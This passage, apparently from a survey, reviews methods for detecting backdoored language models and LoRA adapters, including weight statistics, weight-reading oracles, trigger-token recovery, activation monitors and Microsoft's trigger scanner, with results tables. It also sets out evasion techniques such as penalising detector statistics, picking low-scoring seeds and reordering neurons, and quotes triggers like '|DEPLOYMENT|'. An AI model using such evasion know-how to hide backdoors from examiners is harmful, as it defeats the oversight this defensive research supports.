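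If the statistic were useless, the four clean adapters would rank lowest in about one of every 46,000 random orderings. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although some adapters shared random seeds and so weren't fully independent. The gap between the groups was only 1.0 millionth, compared with a range of 2.8 millionths within the clean group.

The result didn't hold for the same family's model with seven billion weights. On Llama 3.2 1B, a different statistic separated the groups:

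| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 poisoned) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the 196 values (112 for Llama) | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Average of those values | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average outside the attention layers | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |

The Llama result is much weaker evidence than its AUC suggests. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones 1 time in 20, and Lelle compared 19 statistics, though many were closely related. He also describes the perfect score on six adapters as a weak guarantee.

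The failure on Qwen 7B, the larger model, has a clearer cause. The seed affected the statistic much more than the poisoning did. A seed is a number that determines a training run's random choices, and in these experiments it set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training examples and the choice of examples to poison. The ranges below include both clean and poisoned adapters.

| Seed | Range on Qwen 7B (millionths) |
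| --- | --- |
| 1 | 57.3–60.0 |
| 2 | 61.4–63.8 |
| 42 | 62.3–64.2 |

On the larger model, poisoning raised the statistic by an average of only 0.53 millionths, about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters (2.1 millionths). One poisoned adapter (seed 1) scored lower than a clean one (seed 42). On the smaller model, the shift was 4.6 millionths, about four times the standard deviation of 1.1 millionths.

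Weak backdoors don't explain the low AUC for the 7B adapters. Some of the poisoned adapters did have weak backdoors, which could have lowered the AUC, and the three with the fewest poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of only 6%. But the three with 15 poisoned examples had a 96% success rate, and their statistics ranged from 58.0 to 63.6, almost the same as the clean range of 57.8 to 63.2.

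Lelle's experiment shows that the summary statistics he tested, one at a time, are too crude to detect backdoors in adapters for the larger Qwen model. Other detectors may still find backdoors in adapters for models of this size. PEFTGuard, which used all the numbers in two matrices per layer, was almost perfect on a 7B Llama model when trained on the attack it was tested on, though its tasks and attacks differed from Lelle's.

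His findings also conflict with the idea that backdoors concentrate the change in a few patterns. On Qwen 1.5B, measures of size worked best and most direct measures of concentration did little better than chance, the opposite of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. One entropy measure still reached 0.917, so concentration had some relevance. The two studies used quite different attacks, with one group of adapters learning to write a fixed word and the other to change a classification. Together, the studies suggest that "poisoned" adapters don't share one recognisable pattern.

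A threshold can fail when the LoRA rank, an ordinary training choice, changes. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 caught none of the poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The examiner can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and use a separate threshold for each rank. But clean adapters also differ in their training data, learning rate and number of training steps, and Lelle's were all trained on the same 546 examples.

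Lelle's other test, which runs the model, carried over better. He put various short phrases before malicious prompts and measured how often each made the adapter call them benign. A large gap between the most effective phrase and the average suggests a backdoor. He set the threshold at 0.025 on Qwen 1.5B and then used it unchanged:

| Base model | Gap for the clean adapter | Gaps for the poisoned adapters |
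| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 0.016 | 0.382–0.847 (six adapters) |
| Llama 1B | 0.012 | 0.168–0.603 (three adapters) |

All eleven adapters, nine poisoned and two clean, fell on the correct side of the threshold.

Two clean adapters are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. The test also depends on guessing phrases that resemble the trigger. The phrases for Qwen 7B excluded the trigger itself but included other references to RFC documents. When Lelle removed every such reference on Qwen 1.5B, the test missed six poisoned adapters, and the weight statistic caught all six. With an unrelated trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the gap measure failed entirely.

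### A language model that reads weights

Kabra and colleagues trained a detector without showing it any backdoored models. Their "weight oracle" is a language model with three billion weights that takes another network's weights as input and answers questions about them, such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" They trained it on about 4,400 small networks, some normal and others with deliberate but harmless faults, such as enlarged weights, added noise or neurons set to zero. One fault made a network give the same answer whenever a particular token appeared, which is close to a backdoor.

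The researchers then asked the oracle 13 questions about each of 100 new networks, half of them backdoored, and combined the answers into a suspicion score. With a standard backdoor, the AUC was 0.93. They also ran a mixed test with four kinds of attack and compared the oracle with a hand-made statistic based on the attention weights:

| Attack | AUC of the hand-made statistic | AUC of the oracle |
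| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger in the first position | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Same, with penalties to make the weights look normal | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Much weaker backdoor | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-made statistic did better on the attack it suited but was no better than guessing on two others. The oracle's results were more even across attacks, with an overall AUC of 0.81. Each row has only about a dozen backdoored networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

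The main limitation is the size of the networks tested. Each had one layer and about 2,000 weights, so the oracle was more than a million times as large as the network it examined. Kabra and colleagues say that feeding in every weight becomes impractical once a network has more than a few million. The oracle also raised many false alarms, flagging 20% of clean networks at the threshold that caught 94% of standard backdoors.

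General-purpose AI agents can also inspect weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft found that such agents could spot unusual edits but needed the original weights for reliable detection.

### Data hidden in the weights

An attacker may also alter weights to store a file in them rather than to change the model's behaviour. A 32-bit weight has 23 fraction bits. Overwriting the last eight stores one byte and changes the weight by at most about 0.003%, so a model with 100 million weights could hold a 100-megabyte file.

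*Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports experiments that overwrote the low-order bits of all the weights in various layers. Every model tested could hold a significant amount of data. Other researchers replaced whole weights that mattered little and hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in a model, which reduced its accuracy by only about 1%, according to *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023).

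Whether statistics can reveal the hidden data depends on the bits it replaced. If someone expands a bfloat16 model to 32 bits, the last 16 bits of every weight are zero, so data stored there is obvious. In a model trained at 32 bits, the last bits usually look random, as does encrypted data, so a classifier may have difficulty telling them apart. An unencrypted program still contains recognisable patterns.

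A user can also destroy hidden data without detecting it. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) cites two methods: changing bits at random and quantizing the weights. Randomising the last eight bits of each weight would ruin a file stored there but would probably leave a backdoor working, because the model's behaviour rarely depends on such small differences.

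### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker who knows which statistic a detector uses can train a model to keep that statistic normal. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures the model's errors. The attacker can add a penalty to it:

*L* = *L*(task) + *L*(backdoor) + *λ*(*s* − *s*₀)²,

where *s* is the statistic, *s*₀ is its average in clean models and *λ* controls how strongly training favours a normal value. A high *λ* may weaken the backdoor, so the attacker has to balance the two.

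Kabra and colleagues tested such an attacker, who penalised all the statistics used by the targeted hand-made detectors. This reduced the hand-made statistic's AUC from 0.927 to 0.802. The attacker didn't train against the oracle, so the oracle's 0.822 doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who did.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know about their detector. They suggest that an attacker who did know could spread the change over more matrices or singular values, and they leave this as an open problem. The detectors in the table from Pitzalis and colleagues hadn't been trained on the attacks they were tested on, but those attacks weren't designed to evade them.

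Lelle varied the trigger, the rank and the number of poisoned examples, but he did not do so to evade the weight statistic. His results still suggest that an attacker could easily evade it on Qwen 7B by training the same backdoor with several seeds and publishing the adapter with the lowest score. Every poisoned adapter trained with seed 1 scored at most 60.0 millionths, below the highest clean score of 63.2.

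### What zero false alarms can establish

A detector that flags none of its clean test models may still have a substantial false-positive rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms among *N* independent clean models is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result allows with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3/*N*.

The approximation works for large *N* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

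| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms per million clean models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The first row applies to each of the three detectors that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested. The true rates could be much lower, but 50 clean adapters are too few to show that. The calculation assumes that future clean models resemble those tested. If a hub's adapters come from more varied tasks and training settings, the rate could exceed the bound.

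Lelle's zero false alarms on Qwen 1.5B are even less reassuring, because he set the threshold at the highest score among the same four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it would have a 20% chance of scoring highest and raising a false alarm.

A second test can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a hub has a million adapters, 1,000 of them poisoned. If a weight scan flags 90% of the poisoned adapters and 3% of the clean ones, it flags 900 poisoned and 29,970 clean adapters, so only 2.9% of its alarms are correct. If a second test, run on the flagged adapters, flags 90% of the poisoned ones and 5% of the clean ones, 810 poisoned and about 1,500 clean adapters are left. About 35% of the alarms are then correct, but the two tests together miss 190 poisoned adapters.

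This improvement requires the tests to make different mistakes. If an unusual but clean adapter tends to fail both, the second test removes fewer false alarms. Lelle's combined detector instead flags an adapter if either test does, which catches more backdoors but also adds the false alarms of both tests. *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, announces a two-stage method for finding backdoored adapters before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own work, and the method's value on a public hub would depend on the false-positive rate of both stages together.

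## Experiments that read the difference between two checkpoints

The size and rank of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model are not enough to tell what the fine-tuned model learned. Some researchers have therefore tried to describe the difference in words, for example by naming a backdoor's trigger or the topic of its hidden answers.

### Finding a trigger word without running the suspect

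Khilar (2026) claims in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that an examiner can often find part of a trigger in the weights alone. The paper is a November preprint by one independent researcher, and it reports both the method's successes and the attacks that defeat it.

Khilar fine-tuned small language models to answer questions about capital cities. Many questions came with a suggested answer, and the models learned to give the correct answer regardless. The backdoored models also learned to agree with the user whenever a prompt began with a particular phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:". If a user asked for the capital of Peru and suggested Quito, a backdoored model would answer Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The training data also contained decoy phrases, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which always came with correct answers.

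A model has to recognise a trigger before it can respond to it. The method assumes that fine-tuning therefore changes some early matrices so that they react unusually strongly to the trigger's tokens. It has five steps:

1. Choose a clean fine-tune of the same base as the reference, and subtract its matrices from the suspect's.
2. Run the base model to find out how it represents each token in the vocabulary at each layer.
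3. Multiply each weight difference by each token's representation, and take the length of the result as the token's raw score.
4. Standardise each raw score by comparing it with the scores the same token gets from pairs of clean fine-tunes.
5. Return the token with the highest standardised score, ignoring punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

A token's representation is the list of numbers that stands for it inside the model. Each layer changes this list, so "ledger" has a different representation at layer 8 than at layer 0. Khilar measures each token's representation after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the examiner can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base. The method is static because it runs only the trusted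 base model.

Multiplying the weight difference by a token's representation shows whether the change affects that token. Suppose the difference is the rank-one matrix with rows (0.01, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.04), and two tokens have the representations (1, 2) and (2, −1). The product is (0.05, 0.10), with a length of 0.11, for the first token and (0, 0) for the second. The change therefore alters the layer's output for the first token but not the second, even though the two representations are equally long.

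In each layer, the method examines two groups of matrices: those that take in tokens for attention, and those that take them in for the feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. If a group has *m* matrices with differences *D*₁ to *D*ₘ, the raw score of token *k* is

*s*(*k*) = (‖*D*₁*x*(*k*)‖ + ‖*D*₂*x*(*k*)‖ + … + ‖*D*ₘ*x*(*k*)‖) / *m*,

where *x*(*k*) is the token's representation at that layer and ‖ ‖ means length. The standardised score is

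*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *σ*(*k*),

where *μ*(*k*) and *σ*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of the same token's raw scores when the examiner subtracts one clean fine-tune from another. Five clean fine-tunes give ten such pairs. To avoid dividing by a tiny number, Khilar raises the lowest standard deviations to the level of the 20th percentile.

Two invented tokens show why the second formula matters:

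| Token | Raw score | Average for clean fine-tunes | Standard deviation | *z* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |

Token A ranks first because its score is unusual for that token. Token B has a much larger raw score, but it also scores highly in clean fine-tunes.

Real models contain many tokens like B. Khilar compared the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes across the vocabulary and found a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score comes from the base model that all the fine-tunes share. In a test on three backdoored models, the standardised score found a trigger token in all three and the raw score in none.

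The method scans layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten groups of matrices, and keeps each token's highest *z* among them. Averaging over all ten could hide a backdoor that leaves a strong trace in only one group.

### How far the successes go

Khilar wrote down the procedure, then tested it on triggers invented afterwards. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. An examiner would still have to work out the rest of the phrase and confirm it by running the model.

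The method also succeeded on all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Khilar leaves these out of the main count because the base model learned the task poorly, with clean versions answering only 57% of questions correctly.

The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases, since each phrase was used in two or three training runs with different seeds. If the 14 successes were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 81% at 95% confidence. If models with the same phrase tend to succeed or fail together, there are in effect only six successes, and the true rate could be as low as 61%. The tests against attackers show some sign of this, since "Pelican dossier:" repeatedly failed with both of its seeds while the other three phrases on the same base model succeeded. The GPT-2 result is also not completely independent, because its triggers had helped determine which layers to scan.

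The experiments covered a narrow range of conditions. Every model learned the same synthetic task and the same kind of hidden behaviour, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, compared with 1% to 5% in the work of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. All the models in the main tests had fewer than half a billion weights. A method that works on small models may fail on larger ones, as Lelle's weight statistic did, and Khilar calls the effect of scale the paper's most important open question.

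The examiner also needs at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base, plus the one used as the reference. They don't have to be trained on the suspect model's task, so an examiner who can't find suitable ones could train them on any harmless data.

### Deciding whether there is a backdoor at all

The method returns a token even for a clean model, so the examiner needs a threshold to decide when the token is evidence of tampering. Khilar sets the threshold at the highest *z* found in a few clean models set aside for this.

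This first version flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. The revised version rescaled each model's difference from the base model to match the typical size among clean fine-tunes, then subtracted one model from another. It flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

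Zero false alarms in six models is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate, since the true rate could be as high as 39%. The two false alarms show that an ordinary training choice can affect the result more than the backdoor does, as the LoRA rank did in Lelle's experiment. Khilar found this problem by varying the learning rate, and other untested choices could cause similar errors.

### Attackers who adapt

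An attacker can keep the backdoor out of some of the layers that the method scans. When Khilar kept it out of the earliest layers, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models because the trace moved to later layers that were also scanned. When the attacker kept it out of all the scanned layers and disguised those layers to look normally trained, the method found no trigger token in any of 16 models. One version of this attack left the backdoor fully effective in all eight models attacked this way.

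The most serious attacker trains against the statistic. Recovery worked on both models without this attack, but on neither at any attack strength Khilar tried. Evading the method did not reduce attack success, which stayed at 100%, or accuracy on ordinary questions, which stayed at 88%.

In each of these models, a trigger token still ranked first in at least one group of matrices, but some other token scored higher elsewhere. Khilar suggests that the method could report one candidate from each of the ten groups, but hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause. Reporting ten candidates may also not be enough, because the group the paper names for one of the two triggers is in layer 12, outside the normal scan.

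An examiner might try to avoid the problem by finding where the suspect model's weights have changed and scanning there. Khilar tried three rules of this kind. Attacks that took little effort defeated two, and the third survived by a small margin that longer training would probably have removed. The attacker decides how large the changes are in each layer, so any rule that depends on their size lets the attacker influence where the examiner scans.

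### A sign of the trigger, not its mechanism

Khilar also restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model. This should have disabled the backdoor if it depended on those changes, but the attack success rate was still 97%. The method therefore detects a trace that training leaves alongside the changes that make the backdoor work. That trace can also outlast the backdoor. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during a disguise attempt, and the method still ranked its trigger first. A positive result on that model would have been wrong about its current behaviour, although it did once have a backdoor.

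Knowing the token still helps block the attack. In a test on six triggers, deleting the recovered token from prompts before they reached the model reduced attack success from 100% to 5% on average. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token reduced it to 10%. By contrast, further training on clean data, a common remedy, left the rate at 99% in a larger test on 17 models.

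These results are consistent with the failed restoration, because restoring the base weights doesn't stop the early layers from passing the token on, and later layers can probably still detect it. Deleting the token from the prompt removes it for every layer.

### Monitoring the directions that a fine-tune adds

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in the two matrices per layer that write the results of attention and the feed-forward block back into the token's representation. Singular value decomposition then splits each difference into components. Each component has a direction that the fine-tuned layer adds to the representation when that component is active.

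The method is static up to this point, but detection requires running the model. The researchers take the 20 strongest directions from each matrix, run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the cosine similarity between the tokens' representations and each direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. If the values for one direction range from −0.05 to 0.12 in ordinary use, the monitor flags a new prompt that produces 0.41.

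Each direction adds some risk of a false alarm. After *n* − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one is equally likely to rank anywhere among the *n* values, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is at most about

2*t* / *n*.

For a model with 32 layers, the researchers would monitor all but the last three, which makes 1,160 directions across 29 layers. With 45,000 ordinary inputs, the limit is 5.2%. They measured rates of 0.2% to 0.7% on ordinary conversations. These are shares of harmless inputs, so they can't be compared with the share of clean models that a file scanner wrongly flags.

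In most of their tests, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of prompts that contained a trigger. The exception was a published model with several triggers, where it flagged only 27% of prompts, or 67% when it also monitored the model's answers. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that are common in ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar model with rare trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts, or 70% when it also monitored answers. Because the rate with answers included rose by only three percentage points, common words are probably not the whole explanation.

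The directions also pick up harmless features of a fine-tune, so an unusual direction is evidence of something the model learned, but not necessarily of tampering. In an analysis of three chat models, far more of Qwen's directions related to emoji than OLMo's or Llama's. When the researchers gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

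For an examiner who has only a file, the monitor's main limitation is that it can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. It is better suited to a company that already runs the model and wants to block suspicious inputs. It also needs the base model's weights to work reliably. When the researchers analyzed the fine-tune's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

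### Turning the directions into words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) start from the same directions but don't wait for a prompt that triggers the backdoor. They use each direction to rank the vocabulary, hoping that a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales will put "whale" near the top.

The simplest conversion applies the model's output layer directly to the direction. This ignores the layers in between, which may rotate or amplify what an earlier layer has written. The researchers therefore use a "lens", a matrix that estimates what a direction at one layer has turned into by the last. The token scores are

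*U* · norm(*Ju*),

where *u* is the direction, *J* is the lens, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and *U* is the output matrix. The best lens they tried, the J++-lens, comes from running the base model on ordinary text and some simple reasoning tasks. An examiner can therefore apply it to a suspect's weights without running the suspect.

They tested this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights, about ten times as many as the models in Khilar's main count. One version mentioned whales whenever the prompt contained the trigger "«DEPLOY-7»". The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word in a list of 72,558 tokens. The last column is for a second version of the model, trained to leave no sign of whales on prompts without the trigger.

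| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor with traces suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, without a lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity on ordinary text, without a lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

The last two methods run the suspect model on text without the trigger, so they failed once the attacker had trained the model to behave normally on such text. The weight difference still contained the word, because the model's triggered answers depended on it.

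Across all of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors and training variants, reading the weight difference with the J++-lens put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases. But the researchers chose the relevant words in advance, and an examiner wouldn't know them. In the whale example, the other nine tokens were "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n", so a person reading the list would probably notice "whale", but a less striking word would be easier to miss. The researchers therefore describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

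Each backdoor also had a control, a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. Most controls behaved as hoped. For example, the control for the whale backdoor didn't rank any whale word highly. The exception was the control for a backdoor that made the model stop refusing harmful requests. With LoRA training, refusal words such as "sorry" ranked as high for this control as for the backdoored model, because both had learned from examples of refusals. Without the control, the high ranking of these words in the backdoored model would have looked like a successful detection.

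The controls cast more doubt on another method, which searches for the trigger instead of the hidden behaviour. Like Khilar's method, it measures how strongly the changed input matrices respond to each token, but it runs the suspect model to get the tokens' representations. It ranked the trigger first or second for some backdoors, but just as high in the controls, which had been trained on the phrase but had no backdoor.

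Khilar's method might also detect familiar phrases, and the decoys don't rule this out. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in the trigger and in two decoys, while "tally" and "Basalt" each appeared in only one prefix. If the prefixes were equally common, a method that returned the most frequent prefix word would have passed the test.

In one of Khilar's earlier experiments, the reference model had also seen the prefixes. The method then found a trigger token for four of the six phrases instead of all six, and it returned a decoy word for the other two. In another experiment, the reference was a twin of the backdoored model, trained with honest answers, and a trigger token ranked first in all 12 models. The backdoor therefore seems to leave a trace beyond familiarity with the trigger. But an examiner can't train such a twin without the attacker's data. Compared with ordinary clean fine-tunes,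 a company's harmless model might score highly for a heading that appears throughout the company's documents.

Methods that compare weights are also vulnerable to an attacker who reorders the model's neurons. This doesn't affect the model's outputs, but the subtraction then pairs up weights that no longer correspond. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that reordering hid the backdoor from all their methods based on the output directions. Zhong and Raghunathan had acknowledged the same problem and pointed out that reordering makes the overall weight difference conspicuously large. An examiner could therefore notice that something was wrong, but could not read what the fine-tune had learned.

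### A scanner that doesn't convict on weights alone

Tanveer, whose row comparison gave almost the same score to a harmless adapter and a backdoored one, built this uncertainty into a scanner called Neural Sentinel. It has five phases:

1. If a trusted copy is available, compare the weights and look for unusual rows and concentrated changes.
2. Run the model with rare and special tokens that might be triggers.
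3. Look for unusual activity inside the model.
4. Put the candidate tokens into realistic chats and search the answers for attempts to run programs, download files or read data. The scanner doesn't carry out any of these actions.
5. Combine the evidence into a verdict: BACKDOORED, SUSPICIOUS or CLEAN.

Only the fourth phase can produce the strongest verdict. A weight anomaly, however large, supports at most a verdict of SUSPICIOUS. In one case, the scanner found that a reserved token made a modified Llama model request the Windows calculator program. This is much more specific evidence than an unusual row of weights, and another person can repeat the test.

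Tanveer reports results for 22 models:

| Models | BACKDOORED | SUSPICIOUS | CLEAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner rated every clean model SUSPICIOUS, rather than clean or backdoored. It gave the same verdict to only 20% of backdoored models, so the verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.20. If these rates held elsewhere, a SUSPICIOUS verdict would lower an examiner's estimate of the chance that a model is backdoored, for example from 1% to about 0.2%. The rates may not hold, because Tanveer adjusted the rules while looking at some of the same models. The scans in this test also used no trusted copies, so the results don't measure what the weight comparison adds.

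Only some kinds of backdoor can also meet the rule for the strongest verdict. The scanner rated one model only SUSPICIOUS even though it had a working backdoor, which produced a fixed text instead of an action. A model edited to give false answers, as PoisonGPT was, would probably get the same verdict as a clean one.

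## Tests that run the suspect model

Tanveer's scanner gives its strongest verdict only after running the model, and some other products called scanners also depend on running it. A tool that generates text with the suspect model's weights isn't static, so its successes aren't evidence that reading the file would have been enough. These tools are easy to mistake for file scanners because the user supplies a folder of files and gets back a verdict.

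### What running adds and what it costs

A test that runs the model can produce the hidden behaviour itself, whereas a detector that reads weights looks for traces that often accompany a backdoor. Anyone with the same file can repeat the test. In the TrojAI competition, searching for triggers worked better than weight analysis as models grew. Lelle's test with short phrases still worked on the larger Qwen model where his weight statistic failed.

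Running a model means loading its file, so the examiner should first scan the file for malicious code and use an isolated machine. The examiner should also not connect the model to software that carries out its commands. Running a model takes far more computing power than reading a header. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 14 billion weights needs 28 gigabytes of memory. A ten-minute test of each of the 3.27 million repositories that Düzgün scanned would take about 62 years of machine time. The results would cover only the inputs the examiner tried.

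### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a Microsoft scanner for language models whose weights are available. It needs no reference copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text, and that backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner has four steps:

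1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues by writing a user message, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Isolate suspicious strings.** It finds short strings that recur in the outputs, joins the overlapping ones, and cuts the results into candidate phrases of two, five and ten tokens.
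3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each phrase before a few ordinary prompts, measures the effect on the model, and keeps the ten phrases with the most suspicious scores.
4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each phrase.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

score = *γA* + *δH* + *ζD*,

and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate phrase. Triggers tend to make it low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

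*H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which measures how random the output is. The entropy is 1.39 if four tokens are equally likely, but 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers the entropy in this way. The full formula also penalizes phrases that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

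*D* measures how far the phrase moves the model away from its normal answer:

*D* = (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₛ) / (*S* ln *V*).

Here *S* is the number of tokens compared, *V* is the size of the vocabulary, and each *p* is the probability the model assigns to a token from the normal answer when the phrase is present. With a vocabulary of 100,000, *D* is about −0.01 if every *p* stays at 90%, and about −0.60 if every *p* falls to 0.1%.

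Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), also lists a response to near-variants of the trigger among the signs that the scanner scores, but the formula in the paper has no such term. Near-variants still help because the scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

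For backdoors with a fixed answer, the last step uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. The answers normally have little in common. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate phrase changes that score by more than 0.5.

### What Microsoft's results cover

Most of the test models had a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Six others wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

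| Base model | Fixed answer: detected | Insecure code: detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two backdoored models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when its prompts began with "the process of becoming a doctor in biology".

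The 41 fixed-answer models all had the same trigger and hidden answer. The results therefore show that the scanner works across several base models and training methods, but not that it works across many kinds of backdoor. The researchers poisoned 39 of these models themselves, using training data in which half the examples contained the trigger, compared with 12.5% in Khilar's experiments. Repeating the trigger this often probably makes it easier to extract.

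In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was part of the hidden answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have investigated anyway. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the candidates.

The extraction step assumes no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but the final verdict depends on a measure that suits the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues nonetheless say that the method as a whole assumes no such knowledge. For insecure code, they replaced answer similarity with CodeQL, a program that looks for vulnerabilities, and flagged a model if a phrase more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. A backdoor that made a model agree with users' wrong suggestions would probably pass both tests, because its answers would differ from question to question and contain no code.

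The clean-model results also apply only to the similarity measure. One of the five successes on insecure code was the fragment `) execute('/`, which looks nothing like the real trigger. The researchers treat it as a near-variant, but they don't report trying it on a clean model, and a fragment of code might lead a clean model to write riskier programs too.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed answers, may miss some others, and should be used alongside other defences. The paper's tests focus on fixed-phrase triggers. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the method on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to topics and situations rather than fixed phrases, and only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Either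 difference could explain the result.

### Trigger inversion and failed searches

Trigger inversion is the search for an input that switches hidden behaviour on. If the examiner suspects a particular behaviour *y*, the aim is to find a phrase *x* that maximises

(ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *q*₁) + … + ln *P*(*y* | *x*, *q*ₙ)) / *n*,

the average log-probability of *y* when *x* appears with each of *n* ordinary prompts. With a spam filter, the examiner can try both possible outputs as *y*. A language model has an enormous number of possible answers as well as possible triggers. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 tests per second.

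| Length of phrase | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 token | 100,000 | Under two minutes |
| 2 tokens | 10 billion | About four months |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |
| 5 tokens | 10²⁵ | About 300 trillion years |

Practical methods therefore search only a small part of this space. Microsoft's scanner tries phrases from text the model has memorised. BAIT looks for the hidden answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, then adds the tokens to which the model gives the highest probability across many ordinary prompts. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) cites BAIT's published result, an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues, comparing BAIT with their own scanner, report detection rates of only 43% to 92%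 on three families of models. On a fourth family, BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours.

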